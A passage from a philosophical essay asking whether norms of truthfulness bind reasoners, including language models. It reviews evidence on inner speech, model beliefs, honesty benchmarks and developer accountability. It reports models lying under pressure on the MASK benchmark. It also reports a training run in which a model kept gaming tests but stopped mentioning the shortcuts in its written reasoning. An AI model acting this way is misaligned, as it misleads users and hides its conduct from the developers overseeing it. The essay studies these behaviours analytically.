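Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for a complete lack of inner speech, but they admit that many people in their low-inner-speech group reported having some. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, concludes that they have no compelling evidence that anybody lacks it altogether. For years, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt has had people carry a beeper that goes off at random and describe whatever was in their minds at that moment. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, he treats anendophasia as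 an experience to describe faithfully rather than a construct for psychologists to validate. At about 22 per cent of the beeps in such research, people report a definite thought without any words or images. One woman, for example, was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, and the whole question was present at once.

None of the four tasks tests whether people can draw conclusions. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez holds that much reasoning needs no language, but that people need words to think about thoughts, for instance to judge whether one belief supports another. Apel's argument depends on this kind of thinking, because people who accept a norm of truthfulness have to think about their own beliefs. *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* (Bernués and Jorba, 2025) cites a 1981 experiment by Evans and Brooks against him. Participants judged whether arguments were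 valid while repeatedly counting aloud, which makes it very hard to talk to oneself. They did no worse than other participants, and they answered faster.

Bernués and Jorba also describe a study in which Langenhoff and colleagues (2024) taught four- to six-year-olds which toys were "blickets". When someone introduced as an expert disagreed with them, the children became less sure of their answers and looked for more information. Many psychologists think inner speech develops only at six or seven. If so, children can take an objection seriously before they can talk to themselves silently, although those in the study may have been talking to themselves aloud.

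Bermúdez replies that people can reflect on a thought put into spoken or written words as well as silent ones, and the participants who counted aloud probably had the arguments in front of them in print. He also suspects that some of the experiments show only simpler abilities that resemble reflection. These replies reasonably defend his own view, but they don't help Apel much, because reading a printed argument is not an inner dialogue.

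Damage to language in general may harm reasoning more. According to *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, patients who could repeat speech fairly well but had trouble understanding it did very badly on reasoning tasks. However, strokes often damage more than one ability, and some patients with severe language damage can still do some reasoning. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a simple sentence but could still do arithmetic in which the order of the numbers mattered.

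This evidence counts against the idea that people reason by literally talking to themselves. Apel's defenders can say that they never meant that, and that thought has the form of a dialogue whenever someone weighs reasons for and against a conclusion. No questionnaire could refute this version, but it also can't draw support from the experience of inner conversation. Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people with more inner speech thought it was more common in others, so philosophers who talk to themselves a lot may have overestimated how natural Plato's description is.

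Without an inner conversation, it is also less clear how a norm for speakers could govern solitary thought. In an example from Bernués and Jorba, a man sees from the street that the light is on in the flat he shares with his partner, a teacher. He remembers a newspaper's front page about a holiday, recalls that schools close early on holidays, and concludes that she is home. He may do all this without thinking in words. If he then tells a caller that she is out, he has lied, but there was nothing wrong with his reasoning.

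## Whether the argument reaches language models

A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and then usually train further on people's ratings of its answers. Within seconds, it can produce a competent defence of the poker woman's view that debaters may lie, and it can also produce a refutation. Companies and courts also put forward arguments without clearly believing anything, but they depend on employees and judges who understand those arguments, whereas a chatbot answers without any person reading the question.

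Some contributors to online AI forums have suggested that Habermas's norms would bind any competent user of language, including a competent machine. If so, a capable enough model might turn out honest without anyone having to make it so. Whether this would happen depends on three separate questions. Can a model violate a norm of truthfulness, given that doing so requires something like assertion and belief? If it can, does it have to accept the norm in order to reason? And would accepting the norm change what it does?

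### Whether models assert anything

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, answers the first question from within Habermas's theory. Monti argues that each of the three validity claims rests on a relation that models lack. People can claim that something is true because they live in the world and can observe it, that a remark is appropriate because they share a social life with the hearer, and that they are sincere because they have an inner life that their conduct may confirm. A model's output derives statistically from claims that people have made. Monti concludes that models give communicative performances without being communicative agents, and calls them "linguistic machines". Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, had already described them as authors who contribute to discussion without being fully responsible for taking part.

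The premise about truth is the weakest. Someone blind from birth can claim that the sky is blue, relying entirely on other people's word, and many models now search records and run programs, so they get some results of their own. Monti also points out that a chatbot cannot contest or revise its developers' ban on a word. Employees can resent their instructions, but many can't revise them either.

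The premise about sincerity matters more here, since sincerity is truthfulness. Monti says that models have no inner states for their words to match. But Habermas thought that speakers could show their sincerity only through their conduct, and models that carry out tasks have conduct of a kind. If a model reports that a program passed its tests, and we can see from the log that it never ran them, that is the sort of mismatch between words and conduct that Habermas had in mind. Monti can't assume that no inner state lies behind the mismatch, because that is the point in dispute.

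Other philosophers argue that models don't speak, because speaking is an action and actions require intentions. One test for intentions is whether it makes sense to ask if an error was deliberate or a malfunction. A passer-by who gives you wrong directions may be confused or may be misleading you on purpose, but nobody would suspect a satnav of doing that on purpose. On this view a chatbot is like a satnav, only much more complex, and all its goals come from the people who built it.

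Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks such arguments rely mostly on Grice's demanding account of meaning, on which a speaker intends the hearer to recognise her intention. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" makes herself understood without intending that. This is a good reply on whether models use language meaningfully, but a weaker one on whether they can be insincere, because the child has the desire she expresses and a model may not.

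A defender of models could also give up the word "assertion". An airport announcement informs passengers in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it, so perhaps models make "quasi-assertions", which do the same work without beliefs or intentions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, tries to block this reply with an argument that mentions neither:

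1. Cooperative speakers have "discursive respect": they give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation when they decide what to say, and act accordingly.
2. Present-day models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting something requires the ability to transmit knowledge in the way people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
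5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models cannot make assertions.

Liars still count as asserters, because they have the ability and misuse it. Almotahari supports line 2 with a test of reciprocity. In a joint undertaking, people owe respect to partners who respect them. You owe a friend an explanation if you walk away while she is mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no respect for you, since otherwise you would have owed it respect in return.

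The test seems to measure what a speaker is owed rather than how the speaker is disposed to treat the hearer. A volunteer on a telephone helpline might tell callers to hang up whenever they like and truly not mind when they do. They owe her no explanation, yet she takes great care to find out what they need. Almotahari suggests that we owe models nothing because being brushed off cannot harm them. That may well be true, but a speaker whom nobody can wrong might still be disposed to get things right for the hearer. Almotahari would say that this disposition is different in kind when the speaker has no claim to respect in return. The argument then depends on a moral premise about what models are owed, which anyone who thinks models can be harmed will reject.

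Many chatbots, if asked, will output something like "I don't make assertions." If Almotahari is right, that sentence is true and nobody has asserted it. Rähme's account gives the same result for "I am asserting nothing."

Leighton thinks the answer depends on one's theory of meaning. Griceans will exclude models, pragmatists will mostly include them, and those who tie meaning to causal contact with things disagree among themselves. All sides can agree on how models behave in a conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what Paris is known for, and it tells her about the Eiffel Tower. She says she meant Paris, Texas, and it apologises and describes the town's replica of the tower. Leighton calls a system that adjusts in this way norm-sensitive. A norm-responsible speaker would also recognise the mistake as her own and answer for it. Leighton thinks models are norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible.

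Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's inferentialism to language models because it explains meaning by social norms and the inferences that link sentences, without having to settle whether a machine has intentions. They also propose that truth, for a model, is a matter of consensus, which it approaches through training on human ratings. This would be an awkward basis for truthfulness, because raters can prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and a model that matched their preferences perfectly would then be rated highly for false answers.

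Brandom's scorekeeping theory fits companies better than it fits models. Volkswagen was still bound by its commitments after a meeting with regulators ended. A chatbot may give the opposite answer when a user starts a new conversation, and nothing in the exchange holds it to the old one. Developers could build a memory of past claims, but Leighton replies that retrieving a statement is different from treating it as one's own. So even on the theory most favorable to including them, models take part in giving reasons without clearly committing themselves to anything.

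This is a difficulty for Apel's argument as well as for the forum proposals. If a model's output is not assertion, step 3 never applies to it, but people can still follow the model's arguments, find the gaps in them and change their minds. The same was true of the student's arguments in the debating society, although she had opinions that she didn't express, and a model may have none.

### Whether their statements track anything

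A model can be untruthful only if it has some state that its statement fails to match. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for such a state in nine models. They used 500 cases on each of three topics: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would give the higher result. They asked each model sixteen questions about each case. Some were about how likely the event was, and others called for a decision that depended on it.

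They then tried to account for all sixteen answers with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The chance of a "yes" therefore rises with *z* and passes one half at a threshold that α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* determine. If the answers came from unrelated habits, estimating *z* from some of them would be little help in predicting the rest.

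For the most capable models, a model's other answers helped a great deal in predicting held-out answers, and the predictions put these in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. For the best models, the answer to one plain question about probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Strong models were also consistent when the wording changed. An instruction to act if the probability exceeds one third should lead to the same decisions as being told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or being offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was worded as a bet, but this difference was mostly absent in the strongest models.

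So the best models have a state that guides their decisions, and the probabilities they give reflect it fairly well. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to call the state a belief. The experiments covered one-off decisions with two possible answers, but belief also involves how someone responds to new evidence. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads 6 times in 8 tosses, and another has seen 48 heads in 64. Both put the rate at 75 per cent. After eight more tosses, all tails, the first has a record of 37.5 per cent and the second of 66.7 per cent, so the first should lower her estimate far more.

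*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine open models in this way and found that a model could give the same answer but respond very differently to new evidence, depending on how it had received the earlier evidence. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), a summary had the weight of a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. The largest models did no better. A model's statement can still match its present answer, which is all that a norm of truthfulness strictly requires. But the finding casts doubt on a model's claim to be very sure, because there may be no settled fact about how firmly it holds the answer.

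Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the mismatch directly. They asked each of 30 models neutral questions about a fact, several times and in different ways, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also gave each model a prompt that pressured it to say something else, for instance in a press statement, and counted a lie if its answer contradicted that belief. Across 1,500 examples, the lying rates they list for ten leading models ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Those models are now old, and later results vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score on the same benchmark of 88.3 per cent for the open model gpt-oss-120b and about 45 per cent for Code World Model.

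These results somewhat weaken the comparison with a satnav, because a device that gives the right answer when asked neutrally and a wrong one when a wrong one is useful isn't simply malfunctioning. But some of the pressure prompts ask for text that the user will pass on to somebody else. A speechwriter who drafts a false sentence for a minister is complicit in a lie, but the minister tells it. Ren and colleagues designed their examples to involve an intent to mislead but did not check whether the models had that intent, so their count probably includes a good deal of ghostwriting. The cases in which a model misinforms its own user are better evidence.

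A different failure is to answer without having any view. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, runs a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. Among the questions a model does not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that this share was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November at maximum effort. A model with the same rate that got 60 questions in 100 right would answer about 24 of the others wrongly and decline about 16.

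Knowing more does not prevent this. Astra ranked second among all models for factual accuracy on the same test, while Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate of wrong answers, at 1 per cent. The rate also does not distinguish guesses from honest mistakes. A model that gives the wrong capital of Australia may have a settled but mistaken answer, or it may be presenting a random pick as fact. Finding out which would require asking it the same question many times, in different ways.

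On the evidence so far, capable models can violate something very like truthfulness. Under pressure, they produce statements that don't match the states their decisions reveal. People who think only a conscious or responsible speaker can lie will want to call this something other than lying.

### Written reasoning as inner thought

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If Apel is right that thinking is an inner conversation, this text looks like a good candidate for one, and unlike a person's inner conversation, it is recorded.

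The reasoning a language model writes out partly determines its conclusion. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the passages. This makes it harder to say whose belief a statement should match, because the same model may put the chance that a player is the werewolf at 30 per cent after one passage and 60 per cent after another, without either report being insincere.

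Leighton denies that such text amounts to the kind of reflection that responsibility requires. A model may produce text concluding that an action is right and, after a restart, text concluding that it is wrong, without any pressure to reconcile the two. Someone who forgets yesterday's deliberations may do the same, so the lack of memory isn't decisive. Leighton's stronger point is that a person who is shown both conclusions has to defend one, drop one or explain why the cases differ, whereas for a model the earlier text is one more input. Whether this difference will last is an empirical question. Leighton calls it conceptual and says better training won't remove it, but also limits the claim to current systems.

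A training accident at Google shows how far the text can come apart from what a model does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts fell on the model's written reasoning by mistake. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that detects the test and returns the expected answer. The figures come from Google's safety report, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small run that did not feed into any released model. Over its course:

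| | Change |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. The penalty is therefore probably why the model in the other run stopped mentioning them in its reasoning, though it kept taking them.

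Apel's argument already faces a similar problem with people who have little inner speech, since they draw conclusions without talking to themselves. After the accident, the model likewise took many of its shortcuts without writing about them. In both cases, much of the reasoning happens outside the words. The silent shortcuts were not lies, though, because someone can say only what they believe and still leave things out, as Mary did when John asked about her ex-boyfriend. The reasoning that Google's penalty produced would not have violated a norm of truthfulness, so a developer who wants to know what a model is doing needs a stricter norm of candour.

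It is also unclear who a model's written reasoning is addressed to. If nobody else reads it, it is more like the castaway's tide table, which can be faulted only for inaccuracy. Once developers read it to check on the model, it starts to resemble testimony.

### Reasoning well without honesty

The second question was whether a model has to accept the norm to reason. Researchers can come close to varying a model's honesty while holding its intelligence fixed, which Apel could never do with people.

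Ren and colleagues compared 27 models trained with different amounts of computation. Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match in order) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The negative correlation may be largely due to how particular companies trained their models, so it doesn't show that greater capability makes models lie. It does suggest that models don't become more honest just by becoming more accurate.

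*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used steering to change the honesty of a single model. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the numbers a model computes as it writes. The best of three versions raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on Ren and colleagues' benchmark from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. The unsteered model could already produce arguments and answer questions, so neither ability depended on whatever the steering added.

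None of this refutes step 3, since a model, like a human liar, might accept the norm and break it. But there has to be some sign of acceptance, and it's hard to say what that would be in a system that defends or attacks the norm on request. If Leighton is right that models own none of their commitments, they produce good arguments without accepting anything.

Monti's work suggests a reply for Apel's defenders. Models learned from the writing of people who did raise validity claims, so their competence is derivative, and their arguments may be no more a counterexample than a recording of a debate. This is a plausible account of where the ability came from, but unlike a recording, a model can answer a new objection. If Apel's defenders say that the model still isn't reasoning because it has accepted no norms, they have made accepting norms part of the definition of reasoning, and Tugendhat's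 charge of circularity applies to them too.

### Norms from reasoning and norms from training

In practice, developers train models to follow norms of honesty rather than relying on them to derive those norms from the presuppositions of argument. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways, and it sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome present, but arguing for one side at a user's request does not count as lying.

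The second rule resembles the narrower norm that Kettner's account of argument supports, which leaves speakers free to defend positions they don't hold. The first rule goes well beyond what Apel's argument can establish, since a remark about a vase isn't part of an argument. Anthropic can ask for more because it only has to give reasons for wanting this model to be honest, not show that every reasoner has already agreed to the rule. There are good reasons, such as the number of people who will rely on what the model tells them.

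A norm derived from reasoning would apply to every model, even one whose owner had trained it to defraud pensioners. But it would not protect the pensioners, because a reasoner can accept a norm and still ignore it. Training can change what a model does, but it doesn't settle whether the norm is binding. The same is clearly true of steering, which makes a model more honest without giving it any reason to be.

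Training can also have unintended effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten open models only on brief reactions that someone with a particular belief might have, such as the belief that they are incapable. On a questionnaire developed by clinicians, the models then chose answers expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, at levels the training had not covered. Models with the belief of being incapable also said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models with the opposite belief when asked factual questions they had previously answered correctly, although no one had trained them to withhold facts. Training a chatbot to be modest might therefore also make it less truthful.

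Norms are not worse for having come from training. Children usually learn not to lie long before they can say what is wrong with it, and Habermas thought that people understand moral duties only because they grew up among others who had them. A constitution that gives its reasons seems closer to this kind of upbringing than a bare list of rules. The important difference is that a grown child can use the reasons she was given to reject some of her parents' rules. She may decide, for example, that they were too strict about white lies over presents. A model can write a criticism of its constitution, but only its developers can change it.

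The answer to the third question is therefore discouraging for the forum proposals. Even with a sound proof that models must accept truthfulness, developers would have the same work to do. The proof might help as training material, but they would have to test whether it worked better than an unsound one.

### Who answers for what a model says

Suppose the used-car dealer installs a chatbot on his website and instructs it to tell customers that every car has had one owner, and it does so. Even if the chatbot has no duties, the dealer has lied, much as he would have by printing the claim on a sign.

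Now suppose the dealer gives the chatbot the correct logbooks, and it tells a customer that a car has had one owner when it has had four. Nobody has said anything they believed to be false. If the dealer is at fault, it is for carelessness, because he relied on a system that sometimes gives unfounded answers to handle questions about money. Similarly, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

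Duties generally shift to others in this way when the speaker has none. They become duties of accuracy and care, since neither a developer nor a dealer has an opinion about each of a million answers. Leighton divides them among three parties. Developers are responsible for choosing training data and objectives and for disclosing known weaknesses, deployers for where they use a model and with what safeguards, and users for how far they rely on it. Monti's 2024 article adds a shared duty to disclose that a machine wrote a text and to check the text's claims. The division is sensible, but it makes it easy for each party to blame the others. The dealer can blame the developer for a model that guesses, and the developer can point to a warning in the terms of use that the customer may never have seen. Most of the duty should probably fall on the parties who can most easily prevent a mistake, and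 customers are seldom among them.

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a rule for the machine's output that makes it easier to find who is responsible. Suppose a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The system may answer yes or no only if it can present a certificate, a record of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". The certificate might include a committee's finding that payments bought favourable leases, and a threshold of $500,000 above which corruption counts as serious. The citizen can accept the finding and still ask why the threshold is set there, and the institutions that set it have to defend it.

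Jülich argues that machines should be held to a stricter rule than people because a journalist who gets such a story wrong can later correct it or be sued, while a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly in that position. Under the stricter rule, the system would have to withhold some true answers because it lacked documents to support them. That seems reasonable for an accusation of corruption but excessive for a question about a car, where the chatbot could show the customer the page of the logbook.

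The rule doesn't depend on what the machine believes, so it works however the dispute about belief is resolved. It also keeps ordinary truthfulness as a standard for people. If the customer tells her brother that the car has had one owner, she makes an assertion of her own. She is truthful if she believes the chatbot, though careless if the logbook was on the screen and she didn't look.
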